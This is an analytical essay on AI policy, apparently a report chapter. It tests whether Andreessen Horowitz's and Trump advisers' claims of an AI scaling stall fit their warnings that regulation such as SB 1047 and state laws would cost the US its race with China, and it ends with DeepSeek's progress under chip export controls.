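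In October, Andreessen (2023) wrote in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives". He called deaths "a form of murder" if they could have been prevented by an AI that was never allowed to exist. His examples were deaths from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire. He also cited the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that the creators of a technology keep only about 2% of its value. At that rate, for every dollar of value that AI companies lose to regulation, everyone else loses about $49. But the 2% is an average over past technologies and doesn't show how much the next AI model is worth.

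A critic in Fortune (2023) asked whether anyone was seriously calling for slower AI in science and medicine. The question was fair, because the best-known proposal that year was to pause training of the largest general models, and hospitals could have kept using AI to read scans during the pause.

Andreessen's position in 2023 was consistent. In the same manifesto he wrote that the world was "poised for an intelligence takeoff", and someone who expects a takeoff should also expect large losses from a delay.

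The firm's two founders recorded a conversation in April 2024, which the firm posted that June as *The State of AI with Marc & Ben*. According to a16z's transcript, Horowitz wondered whether humans were "the asymptote", a level that models would approach but not pass, because models learn from human descriptions of the world. He was still sure that models would become a hundred times better in knowledge and accuracy.

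Andreessen replied with what he called the "extreme bull case" for a hundredfold improvement, and warned that almost every point in it was controversial. People he trusted had told him that training a model for much longer on the same data still worked, and he said that a shortage of chips was holding back every AI that anybody used. He also said that developers could get a model to solve problems step by step and then retrain it on the answers, which is roughly how the reasoning models that OpenAI began releasing that September work. He had therefore described two ways past a ceiling, more compute and step-by-step training, seven months before he talked of one.

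### What SB 1047 required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, and the state Senate passed it 32 to 1 in May (Fortune 2024). The bill covered models whose training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. In July, Qureshi (2024) noted in *Compounding Intelligence*, a Mercatus Center study, that no publicly known model had yet used that much compute.

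The firm's main attack on the bill, a letter to Wiener dated 2 August (Andreessen Horowitz, 2024), describes the duties in the draft at the time. The draft required developers to protect a model against theft, write a safety and security protocol with detailed testing procedures, and be able to shut the model down completely before training began. It also required yearly reviews, an outside auditor and a certificate, signed under penalty of perjury, describing the "critical harms" that the model might cause, meaning harms on the scale of mass casualties or $500 million in damage.

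California's attorney general could seek a penalty of 10% of the cost of the model's computing power for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For a model that cost $100 million to train, those penalties would be $10 million and $30 million. The attorney general could also ask a court to order the model's shutdown or deletion.

As with the European threshold, a developer who met the duties could train a model of any size, so this was not a compute cap. The bill came closest to a prohibition in requiring "reasonable assurance" that a model would not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which could have kept a model off the market because of its danger rather than its size.

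Later in August, legislators softened the bill by removing the perjury penalty and a planned state regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and by exempting developers who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill anyway on 29 September, objecting that it singled out the largest and most expensive models when smaller ones could be just as dangerous. Zeff (2025) reports in *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI's dangers* that Newsom also echoed the industry's warnings about stifling the AI boom. One guest told Zeff "Thank god, AI is still legal" at a party to celebrate the veto.

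### The firm's case against the bill

Andreessen Horowitz had a large stake in the outcome. The letter, signed by its chief legal officer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy, mentions investments in nearly 100 AI developers. He argued mostly about the cost of complying with the bill and said very little about what larger models could do.

Ramaswamy wrote that large companies have "armies of lawyers", while startups would have to pay outside counsel. Officers would have to swear to judgements about unlikely disasters, so their lawyers would tell them to list every risk they could think of, which would make the certificates less informative. Auditors would have no agreed standards to apply. If the attorney general forced a developer to shut a model down, every startup that had built a product on it would lose the model too. In an interview on the firm's website, a16z partner Anjney Midha called the bill a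 "regressive tax on AI innovation".

The $100 million threshold limits how regressive such a tax could be. For illustration, suppose compliance costs $2 million for a model of any size. That is 0.4% of a $500 million training run and 2% of a $100 million run, and a developer below the threshold pays nothing. Ramaswamy answered that many young AI companies already raise more than $100 million to train models, and that the draft set no minimum for "derivatives", so anyone who modified a covered model in any way might have duties under the law.

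The derivatives rule mattered most for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. A developer cannot switch off the downloaded copies. Wiener said the shutdown duty applied only to models within the developer's control, while Ramaswamy read the text as covering the original model wherever it was. If Ramaswamy was right, a cautious company would have kept its largest models private, and startups that relied on free models would have lost access to new ones.

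In his letter, Ramaswamy warned that developers would leave California to escape the bill, but he also complained that it would apply to developers with no connection to California. If it did, leaving would not help them. If they could instead escape by moving to Texas, California would lose jobs and tax revenue, but the country would keep nearly all the value of their models.

### Did the loss depend on scaling?

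Safety duties generally cost a developer the same, in legal fees for example, whether or not its new model is better than the last one. Andreessen Horowitz therefore does not seem to contradict itself by claiming both that AI scaling has stalled and that limits on AI would forfeit enormous value.

But the bill's duties applied only above a compute threshold, and a developer who found them too expensive could stay below it. The most that the bill could cost such a developer is therefore

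loss = the smaller of K and V(C) − V(C₀),

where K is the cost of complying, V(C) is the value of the model the developer would otherwise have trained, and V(C₀) is the value of the best model below the threshold. Take the invented example from earlier, in which ten times more compute adds 2 a year under a stall and 40 without one, and suppose that compliance costs 5. Without a stall the developer complies and loses 5. Under a stall the developer stays below the threshold and loses only 2. If more compute adds nothing at all, the loss is zero, however burdensome the duties are.

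By the firm's account in November, the leading models had already reached a ceiling, and they were all below the bill's threshold. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, and Qureshi gives 5 × 10^25 for Google's Gemini Ultra. If those models were at the ceiling, a company could have stopped at 9 × 10^25, never hired an auditor, and given up almost nothing. The same goes for open-weight models. Meta's Llama 3.1, the largest of them at the time, was below the threshold, and its successors could have stayed there if there was a ceiling.

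The letter's argument about startups also depends on continued scaling. Ramaswamy predicted that the bill would soon cover many startups because training compute was growing 4.1-fold a year, or tenfold every 20 months. Startups would follow that trend only if larger training runs gave them better models.

He also counted three existing models as above a threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations, but that threshold applied to fine-tuning a model the bill already covered. The threshold for training a new model was 10^26. He compared the bill to the export controls of the 1990s, which would have caught today's smartphones, but he overlooked that the bill covered only training runs costing more than $100 million. As chips get cheaper, a run of 10^26 operations would eventually cost less than that and no longer be covered.

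The firm had better replies. The draft let the new state regulator change the definition of a covered model from 2027, with few constraints. If the regulator had set a threshold below the ceiling, developers would have had no easy way to avoid the rules. Reinforcement learning also uses training compute, so someone who thought only pretraining had stalled could expect the threshold to hinder new methods.

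A ceiling on AI capabilities would also have supported the firm's argument that the bill was unnecessary. Ramaswamy wrote that building bioweapons and launching large cyberattacks were already crimes, and that the benefits to California were "essentially nil". If models have stopped becoming more capable, they have probably also stopped becoming more dangerous, which leaves less for a safety law to prevent. SB 1047 could have achieved little and still imposed some burden, but that supports only a modest claim about loss, and Ramaswamy called the burdens "tremendous".

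### The ceiling remarks of November 2024

Andreessen and Horowitz made their remarks on a podcast released on 5 November 2024, according to the Observer. That same day, four days after their firm issued a joint statement with Microsoft, they discussed the policies AI startups need in *New AI Policy Update on Safety, Censorship & Unexpected Risks* (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2024). The two are very probably the same episode. If so, the founders described a ceiling on AI in the same conversation in which they argued about how the government should treat it.

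As evidence, Andreessen said that rivals had caught up with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, the former leader. Horowitz thought the improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 was smaller than those between earlier generations. He added that more chips were no longer bringing the same gains. TIME grouped the remarks with the news reports about Orion.

Rivals catching up is weak evidence of a ceiling, because it would also happen if several companies trained models with roughly the same compute. They had done so, since nobody yet had a cluster for the next big step. Horowitz had suggested another explanation in April, when he pointed out that a startup can "distill" a large company's model by training a cheaper one to imitate it. Companies that do this will tend to end up near the leader's level, whatever that level is.

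The firm did not conclude that AI was a poor investment. Earlier in 2024 it had set aside $2.25 billion for AI applications and infrastructure, and an investor can reasonably expect profits to move to applications when the underlying models become alike. Limits on the use of AI would reduce the value of those applications. But SB 1047 was mainly about how companies develop the largest models, so this expectation gives little support to the campaign against the bill.

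### Whether the claim about lives survives

Andreessen's sentence about murder concerns AI that regulation "prevented from existing", meaning future systems. If the leading language models have hit a ceiling, the next ones will save few lives that today's can't, and his claim would have to rest on lives saved by other kinds of AI.

Two possibilities are wider use of existing models in hospitals and cars, and specialised systems. Neither depends on training runs of 10^26 operations. Qureshi writes that in the sciences, specialised systems had mattered more than language models, and gives the example of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins.

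As an invented example, suppose that existing and specialised AI will save 1,000 lives next year, and that a larger language model would save another 10 if there is a ceiling and 500 if there is not. Pausing larger models for a year would then lead to 10 more deaths with a ceiling and 500 without one, while banning AI in medicine for a year would lead to 1,000 either way. If there is a ceiling, Andreessen can still say that slowing medical AI would lead to more deaths, but his claim about "any deceleration" goes too far.

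The manifesto also counts only the deaths it expects slowing AI to cause. Andreessen accepted in the June essay that AI would help criminals, terrorists and hostile governments, and slowing it could save some of the people they would otherwise harm.

### What Andreessen said later

In *Is AI Slowing Down?*, an October 2025 episode of the firm's podcast, Labenz and Torenberg (2025) discussed whether progress was slowing or people were only getting used to breakthroughs. Around the same time, Andreessen was stressing how many people used AI. Nonzero's *Is Marc Andreessen just flat-out dumb?*, a hostile newsletter article, quotes him calling the technology "hyperdemocratizing" because about 600 million people used it and billions soon would. That argument rests on the value of people using AI, so a ceiling on AI's capabilities would not weaken it much.

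By 2026 Andreessen was describing AI progress with no sign of a ceiling. In a January episode of The a16z Show, described in *Marc Andreessen's 2026 Outlook* (2026), he compared AI to electricity and the steam engine, and discussed state and federal regulation as a challenge for the industry. In *Marc Andreessen* (2026), an interview on Lenny's Podcast later that month, he said that without AI "we'd be in a panic right now" about the economy. He also called AI the philosopher's stone, as he had in the manifesto.

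The clearest change is in an April interview, posted as a16z's *Marc Andreessen on AI Winters and Agent Breakthroughs* (2026). Its topics include breakthroughs in reasoning and coding agents, the parallels between scaling laws and Moore's Law (the long-running doubling of the number of transistors on a chip), and a coming shortage of compute. Someone who thought more compute brought little improvement would have no reason to worry about a shortage for training, though running models for more users also requires chips.

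It is unclear whether Andreessen ever explicitly retracted his 2024 remark. He may have changed his mind when reasoning models arrived, and he had already described the idea behind them. If so, his 2026 position is consistent in that he sees rapid progress and large losses from slowing it, much as he did in 2023.

The April interview raises a different problem for the claim that limits on AI would forfeit enormous value. Andreessen argued that both utopians and doomers are too optimistic about the pace of change, because eight billion people are slow to adapt. According to Latent Space's summary of the conversation, *Marc Andreessen introspects on The Death of the Browser, Pi + OpenClaw*, the real bottleneck may not be the models. If institutions are holding AI back, delaying the next model forfeits less in the short run, because companies and governments have yet to absorb the current one.

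### The Mercatus paper

Qureshi's study, published while the California bill was before the legislature, comes closer to making both claims in one text. He expected AI to keep improving as compute, data and algorithms did. He also thought language models might level off at about human ability, partly because data was short. By rough estimates, human-level AI needed 100,000 to a million times more text than was available, but untapped sources might supply 10 to 100 times more. Synthetic data, which models generate for their own training, would help, but probably not enough to produce superhuman AI beyond the GPT-5 generation.

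Qureshi nevertheless expected large gains, for reasons that didn't depend on language models continuing to scale. He thought that much of the return would come from people adapting AI to particular tasks, such as designing molecules, and that future systems would combine language models with other components, such as the look-ahead search in game-playing programs. This argument from new methods and deployment is coherent. His forecast that language models would remain poor at unfamiliar problems looks weaker, given the mathematics scores of 2026.

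His two arguments against limits fit together badly. He argued that attempts to curb AI would be futile because the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost $100,000 in under seven years, which a university laboratory could afford. He also argued that heavy regulation could stop the United States from realising AI's benefits, as he believes happened with nuclear power, where regulators approved no new reactors between 1979 and 2012. But the efficiency gains that make limits futile also reduce the value that limits can forfeit, as with the compute cap discussed earlier. The remaining loss is mostly relative to rivals who did not slow down.

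Qureshi opposed mandatory safety tests as premature, but thought it reasonable to require developers to disclose training runs above a certain size and large data centres to check who their customers are. A year later Wiener tried again with SB 53, a narrower bill that relied mainly on disclosure, and Newsom signed it in September 2025.

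## The White House after GPT-5: no take-off, but a race with China

Two days after OpenAI released GPT-5, David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, wrote that the people who feared the technology most had been wrong about it. He had spent that summer telling audiences that the United States must win an AI race against China, and a year later he was warning that regulation could make the country lose. His post claimed that AI had not taken off, which is different from claiming that it had levelled off, so he is a less clear example than he seems of an official who believes both that AI has stalled and that limits would be ruinous. Whether his warnings are consistent with the post depends on what he thinks the winner of the race would get.

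### The "Goldilocks" post

On 9 August 2025 Sacks argued against the prediction of a "rapid take-off", in which the leading AI model learns to improve itself, leaves every rival behind and soon becomes a superintelligence, far more capable than any person. He thought the opposite was happening. The leading models were clustering around similar benchmark scores, and companies kept overtaking each other, which he thought should be impossible once one of them had taken off. Models were also specialising in coding, mathematics or a particular personality, whereas the theory predicted one model that would be best at everything. The economics blog Marginal Revolution carries his full text in an approving post, *David Sacks is correct*.

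Sacks called the situation "Goldilocks". Five major American companies were competing at the frontier, which he thought brought out the best in all of them and helped the country in the race with China. Lichtenberg (2025), in *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate*, could not tell which five he meant, since at least eight could qualify. Sacks was also glad that no single company held all the power, because he feared that a government might use a dominant company for censorship. He said open models offered 80–90% of the capability at 10–20% of the cost, and he expected startups to build specialised products on top of the general models. He also expected people to keep their jobs, because models needed careful prompting and checking and were "still at zero" at setting their own goals.

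Sacks wrote that nobody was running away with the lead, which can be true whether the field is moving slowly or very fast. He warned twice that the situation might change. He did not write that models had stopped improving, and he reported strong gains in quality, usability and price for performance at all the top companies.

Sacks's observation is also weaker as a forecast than as a description. People who expect a take-off think it will start once AI can do most AI research by itself. Until then, they would expect several companies with similar resources to produce similar models, as Sacks saw. The clustering showed little more than that no company had taken off by August 2025.

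Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior policy adviser on AI and a former general partner at Andreessen Horowitz, went further. In the weeks after GPT-5 he posted that the idea of imminent AGI (artificial general intelligence) had been "a distraction and harmful and now effectively proven wrong". AGI usually means AI that can match people at most kinds of mental work. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *Yes, AI Continues to Make Rapid Progress* (2025) that this was reasonable if "imminent" meant within six months or perhaps a year. If it meant within several years, one model could not prove the idea wrong, and GPT-5 was the only evidence Krishnan had given. GPT-5 was poor evidence even for a slowdown, because OpenAI had not made it by scaling up.

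Krishnan's remark is the closest either official came to claiming that scaling had stalled, but it doesn't amount to that claim, because someone can think AGI is a decade away and still expect each new model to be much better than the last.

### A race for market share

The Financial Times reported that Washington had turned to making American chips and models dominant because officials no longer saw AGI as a risk. Mowshowitz objected in his August post *GPT-5* that this gets the order of events wrong, since the administration had already been pursuing market share for months.

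Sacks described what winning the AI race would look like before GPT-5's release. MeriTalk's *Sacks Lays Out How US Can Win AI Race* reports that he told a Washington conference on 10 June 2025 that if American technology made up about 80% of global compute in five years, "that means that we won". In July, Washington Examiner's *White House AI czar says US must outcompete China in technology innovation* reported that he used the same figure for American companies' market share. If Huawei, the Chinese technology company, had 80% instead, he said, it would mean "we did something very, very wrong".

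The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) on 23 July, about two weeks before GPT-5 was released. The plan opens by describing a race for "global dominance" and predicts that whoever has the largest AI "ecosystem" will set the world's standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. Crowdfund Insider's *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025) reports that Sacks said the United States had to win to remain the leading economic and military power. Neither the plan's opening nor his statement depends on a take-off or on any particular view of scaling.

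Selling AI abroad is a large part of the White House's strategy. Michael Kratsios, who directs its Office of Science and Technology Policy, reminded his Indian hosts that Trump had repealed a Biden-era rule that limited AI exports and put countries like India in a second tier (Kratsios, 2026, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*).

### The fight over state laws

At home, the administration mainly targeted state regulation. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. Supporters warned that without this provision the United States would lose to China.

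According to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium, For Now*, opponents of the ten-year moratorium on state AI enforcement included legislators from all 50 states, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors. A compromise would have shortened it to five years and exempted some state laws, but collapsed during the final session. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the measure. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025) describes the vote as a loss for Sacks and Kratsios, who had backed the moratorium, and for Microsoft and Meta, which had made it a top priority.

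Trump tried again in December with an executive order against state AI laws. Bove reports that the order tied global dominance to companies being "free to innovate without cumbersome regulation". A president can direct federal agencies by executive order but cannot repeal a state's law, so the order was weaker than the measure the Senate had rejected. At Davos the next month, Sacks said he worried about losing the race if the states ended up with 1,200 different AI laws.

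Many of the laws at stake had little to do with frontier models. Senator Maria Cantwell, who co-sponsored the amendment, gave robocalls, deepfakes and the safety of self-driving cars as examples in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. Such laws limit how people use AI, so an official could consistently oppose them and believe that scaling has stalled.

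### How large is the lead?

In September 2025, Broadband Breakfast's *Trump AI Advisor Touts Plan to Secure U.S. Leadership* (2025) reported that Sriram Krishnan saw "an insurmountable lead" for the United States if it built enough. He wanted enough data centres and energy to train increasingly large models, which suggests he still thought larger models were useful. He also gave the race with China as one reason why "we don't want California to set the rules for AI". The next day he said of the race that "the metric is market share". He suggested measuring it by counting the tokens that models process around the world, but Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025) points out that the Chinese ones would be hard to count.

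By the following summer, Sacks was describing a much smaller American lead. He estimated in June that the country was only six to nine months ahead and could lose its lead through overregulation, according to Moriarty (2026), *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*. In July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which topped a front-end coding leaderboard. Sacks complained that America was "tying itself in knots" with bans on data centres and a push for federal agencies to approve models before release. "This is how you lose the AI race," he wrote, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation*. He still told Axios that the country would win if it kept to Trump's approach. Krishnan, who had left the White House by then, argued in Law Disrupted's *Inside White House AI Policy* that the American advantage was narrower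 than many people assumed and that keeping it required lighter regulation.

The argument against regulation therefore depended little on the size of the lead. The possibility of an insurmountable lead was a reason to keep California from making rules, and a lead of only a few months was a reason to avoid federal ones. Sacks had already drawn the same lesson from the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 in January 2025.

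His reaction to Kimi K3 is also hard to reconcile with the Goldilocks post, which treated leapfrogging as a sign of healthy competition. The two are consistent if he wants only American companies to do the leapfrogging. But by his own account of how the field works, a rival briefly topping one leaderboard is normal and is little evidence about American policy. His reaction is easier to defend as a warning about the future effects of new rules.

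### What a few months are worth

Suppose the best models improve by s points a month on some scale, and the United States is g months ahead. Its lead in capability is then

lead = s × g,

and a rule that delays the leader by d months costs s × d at the frontier. The Epoch Capabilities Index, discussed earlier, rose by about 1.3 to 1.6 points a month between May 2025 and September 2026. At that rate, a lead of six to nine months is worth 8 to 14 points. The difference between Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-6 Astra was 11, so this is a substantial advantage. A month's delay would cost about a point and a half.

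If progress stops, so that s falls to zero, the follower reaches the leader's level in six to nine months, whatever rules the leader has. Delay does not set the leader back at the frontier, because there is nothing further ahead to reach. Anyone who fears losing a six-month lead must therefore think that models are still improving. Sacks does, so he avoids the contradiction of fearing that loss while believing in a stall.

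In his post, Sacks declared the take-off scenario wrong, which undercuts the most dramatic reason to worry about a delay of a few months. If a take-off were coming, a short delay could decide who controlled a superintelligence. Without one, a rival eight months behind would have the equivalent of today's American models in eight months, which may be unwelcome but is hardly a permanent defeat.

Even with flat returns, the race could also matter because of market share, military use or the chance that a stall might end. Sacks relies mainly on market share, which matters for long only if early customers stay, and the evidence on that is mixed. Mowshowitz notes that the three leading American companies run their models on three different kinds of chip and that users barely notice when they switch between the models. Companies may find it harder to switch once AI is built into software they already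 depend on, such as Microsoft's Office 365, which has more than 400 million paid seats.

It also matters whether Sacks means the market for chips or the market for models. He has argued that it is better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to develop its own. By that standard, a foreign company that downloads a Chinese model and runs it on Nvidia hardware is a partial success for the United States, though it is a defeat if the measure is whose models people use.

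His second reason is military. In June 2025 he said that losing the race would alter the balance of power "in a very unfavorable way". If models stopped improving, military advantage would come from building existing ones into weapons, logistics and intelligence. State laws on deepfakes or safety tests for new models would hardly affect that. He acknowledged that a stall might end, writing that things "could change", but did not base his argument on that possibility.

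### Alexander's arithmetic

Even if a delay of months would matter, safety rules might not cause one. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, tried to estimate the delay in late 2025, and the 1% estimate mentioned at the start is his. His *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* considers the two most discussed state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, along with a proposed federal bill. They would mainly require the largest companies to publish safety policies, test whether their models could help with mass-casualty attacks, report bad results and protect whistleblowers.

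Alexander estimated the yearly budgets of METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that already run such tests, at $5 million and $15 million. He allowed $25 million for a big company to do the same work, or 0.1% of the cost of training GPT-6, which he put at $25 billion or more. He multiplied that by ten to allow for complexity, staff and delay, which gave the 1%, and added perhaps another 1% for the next round of rules. If the United States has ten times China's compute, a 2% rise in training costs reduces that to about 9.8 times.

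His figure for GPT-6 is probably far too high, given the estimates of training costs reported earlier. A better comparison might be Epoch's figure of about $9 billion for all of OpenAI's research compute in 2025. Testing would then cost about 0.3% of that, or 3% with the tenfold allowance, and the American advantage would fall to 9.7 times, so the mistake hardly matters.

Alexander also equates a tenfold advantage in compute with a lead of one to two years. If the lead shrinks with the logarithm of the advantage, as scaling laws suggest, his figures convert into time as follows. The last row uses an estimate he takes from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, of how selling advanced American chips to China would change the advantage.

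| Change | US compute relative to China | Time lost from the lead |
|---|---|---|
| Safety rules add 2% to training costs | 10 times → 9.8 times | 3 to 6 days |
| Safety rules add 10% | 10 times → 9.1 times | 2 to 4 weeks |
| US sells advanced chips to China | 10 times → 2 times | 8 to 17 months |

Alexander's main complaint, about the bottom row of the table, is that Sacks opposed safety rules in the name of the race while working to loosen controls on chip exports. Loosening those controls could shrink the American lead far more than the safety rules would. Sriram Krishnan answered that the United States sold China only older chips, in limited numbers, and that those sales slowed Huawei's development by taking revenue from it. Sacks had said in June 2025 that he wanted "a large compute differential" over China, so he can't dismiss the loss by saying that compute has stopped mattering, an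 argument that would make every row of the table irrelevant.

### A tax or a speed limit

The best answer to this arithmetic is the objection mentioned at the start, that extra coordination slows everything else down. It comes from Rohit Krishnan, who writes the blog Strange Loop Canon and is not the White House adviser. In *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, he agrees with most of Alexander's points but thinks the cost is the wrong thing to measure. Facebook's legal department has about 2,000 of the company's 80,000 employees, or 2.5%, but he thinks it slows the business by much more than that. He also worries that rules accumulate, as they did in finance after 2008 and in aviation after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

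Alexander replied in the comments that his tenfold allowance already covered this friction, so adding more would count it twice. Krishnan accepted 1–2% as a reasonable estimate of the extra cost, but he saw friction as a limit on speed, while Alexander treated it as a tax.

Neither had measured it. If rules delayed each new model by a month, they would cut a lead of six to nine months by 11–17%, much more than the few days in the table. If companies ran the tests while they finished the model, the delay could be close to zero. Since 2023 China has required security assessments before companies offer generative AI to the public. Abiri (2025) reports in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that the first of these delayed Baidu's ERNIE Bot by about six months. Once the paperwork was standard, most leading Chinese models were cleared within weeks. The Chinese rules are largely about political content,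 so they are an imperfect guide to safety tests, but they suggest that a new approval process causes the longest delays at the beginning. They also complicate Sacks's complaint that the rest of the world "won't play by our rules", because Chinese companies already have their own approval process.

Rohit Krishnan listed five factors that decide whether AI rules would make America lose the race with China, including the speed of take-off, how quickly China catches up and how much the rules slow companies down. Giving each factor four possible values produces 1,024 possible worlds. He had Anthropic's Claude simulate them and found that regulation had a slightly negative effect on average, though he did not claim the result was accurate. Alexander objected that a world in which rules slow America by 1% should not count the same as one in which a lack of rules leads to human extinction.

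In Krishnan's decision tree, the worst outcome occurs when AI improves itself, the race is close and rules slow companies down. In that case, he writes, "every month matters". But Sacks rejected the first condition in August 2025. Krishnan also doesn't share all of Sacks's programme. He thinks restrictions on chip sales are probably good, and that safety work can help if the rules are specific.

### Convergence, read two ways

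Like Sacks, Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, observes that models are converging, but he reaches the opposite conclusion about regulation. He uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the idea that a country must give up safety rules to win the race. He argues that this idea depends on three assumptions: that a burst of speed produces a lasting lead, that safety rules slow companies enough to matter, and that winning brings more security than racing without regulation takes away.

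To counter the first, Abiri cites Stanford's AI Index. On a leaderboard where people vote between anonymous answers, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 during 2024. The gaps narrowed even though the United States had about ten times China's compute and attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024, against China's $9.3 billion.

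Part of that convergence comes from the tests. The best models were already close to full marks on MMLU, so a follower would have closed the gap there even if it was far behind on harder work. A short lead can also last. If American companies stay about eight months ahead, China will get every American capability eight months later, but the United States will always have the better models. That could be very useful to an army. Abiri concedes that the bargain might be rational if a year's superiority were decisive, but he thinks the main result of the lead is that rivals get the same dangerous capabilities a few months later.

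His evidence on the second assumption is weaker. He points out that British financial firms that tested products under a regulator's supervision reached the market 40% sooner than through ordinary authorisation, and that American drug reviews fell from a median of 26.6 months to about 9.9 after Congress reformed them. Both examples show that good regulation is faster than bad regulation, but the White House is comparing regulation with none, and neither example shows how much even a well-run approval process would slow AI.

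### How companies used the race

Abiri also describes companies presenting their own wishes as matters of national security. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, published in spring 2026, gives examples from lobbying. While fighting SB 1047, Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that warned Californians the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". In 2025 the American Edge Project, a group funded by Meta, ran advertisements about protecting the country's lead, while its chief executive argued against a patchwork of state laws. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its submission on the AI Action Plan, and cited China to support requests ranging from faster data centre construction to looser copyright rules for training data.

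Tech executives were warning about competition with China years before GPT-5. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told senators that restricting American work on facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. According to the New Yorker, Sam Altman told intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official concluded that it was a sales pitch.

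The China argument may be sound even if it is convenient for those who make it, and people with the opposite aims have used it too. Dario Amodei invokes China to argue for tighter controls on chip exports, which Nvidia opposes. Transformer discloses that its main funder also funded some of the research institutions that shaped the Biden administration's policy. The lobbying mostly shows that appeals to competition with China are a poor guide to which policy would help, since companies have used them to support contradictory ones.

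Transformer's more damaging evidence is about China itself. The government's AI+ Initiative, its most comprehensive plan for the technology, does not mention AGI or superintelligence and concentrates on spreading AI through industry. In its latest five-year plan, the government promises only to "explore development paths" for general AI. If this reflects Beijing's real priorities, the United States is not in a race to build superintelligence first. Rohit Krishnan doubts that this evidence is safe to rely on, because the heads of some Chinese AI companies believe in superintelligence and the Communist Party can redirect money very quickly.

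### The best defence

The same evidence helps defenders of Sacks's version of the race, which never depended on AGI. If China aims to put its AI to work everywhere, then the two countries are competing over adoption. *Tokenpolitik*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argues that the world power that generates tokens most effectively will lead the international system, and that the main question is who will supply AI to key regions of the world. In *The Real AI Race Isn't About Models, It's About Compute*, a Council on Foreign Relations podcast, the host Sebastian Mallaby described a major speech in which Xi Jinping set out a plan for China to become the world's top provider of AI.

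A defender can add that adoption matters more when several models are about equally good, because customers then choose by price, availability and fit with their existing systems. Rules that raise prices or limit supply could drive them to a Chinese alternative that is nearly as good. On this argument, flat returns would increase the harm from some regulation, whereas at the frontier they reduce it.

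But it applies only to some rules. If a law requires approval for each new model, and new models are no better than old ones, a company waiting for approval will lose few customers by selling its current model in the meantime. Approval rules reduce a company's market share only while models are improving quickly enough for buyers to care about the newest one. A ban on new data centres, however, limits how many customers a company can serve with any model, old or new. Sacks complained about both in July 2026, but only his complaint about data centres would still hold if models stopped improving.

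Alexander concedes that rules on the use of AI can also leave the country with fewer AI customers. Colorado's AI Act of 2024, for example, requires schools, hospitals and businesses that make decisions with AI to assess it for discrimination every year and to offer people an appeal. He expects some small organisations to avoid AI altogether because of such duties, and he thinks China has its best chance of winning in applications.

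## DeepSeek and Kimi: progress by better methods under chip export controls

Kimi K3, which Sacks took as a warning in July 2026, came from a company that cannot legally buy America's best chips. The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and has tightened the rules since. Compute caps are rare, and these export controls are the closest thing to one. They also test the idea that limits could forfeit a lot of value even after a stall in pretraining, because they would hold back new methods. Chinese developers have had less compute than their American rivals. A limit on compute forfeits little if better methods made up for that gap, but a lot if the methods themselves depend on compute. In the second case, compute still matters and the claim that scaling has stalled has to be narrowed.

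The export controls differ from a cap on training runs in three ways. They restrict which chips a company can buy but not how long it can run them, so a developer with older chips can still train a large model at greater expense. They also limit how many customers a developer can serve, which a cap would not. And they don't restrict American developers, so Chinese developers can learn from American models built without such limits.

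### DeepSeek's V3 and R1

DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou that grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer, released its language model V3 in December 2024 and a reasoning model built on it, R1, a month later. According to DeepSeek's technical report, it trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. Nvidia had made the H800 for China to comply with the first export controls. The chip has the same peak speed as the H100 but worse memory and slower links between chips (Denain and Wu, 2026, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*). The US extended the controls to the H800 in October 2023.

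V3's final training run took 2.788 million chip-hours. DeepSeek priced them at $2 each, which gives $5.6 million, about a hundredth of the estimated cost of a current frontier run. DeepSeek disclosed that this figure excludes earlier research and experiments, and it also excludes salaries. Final runs took about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute spending in 2024. Denain and Wu found shares of 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two Chinese developers whose stock-market filings disclosed the totals. Nobody has a comparable figure for DeepSeek, but at those rates a $5.6 million run would imply roughly $25 million to $60 million of research compute.

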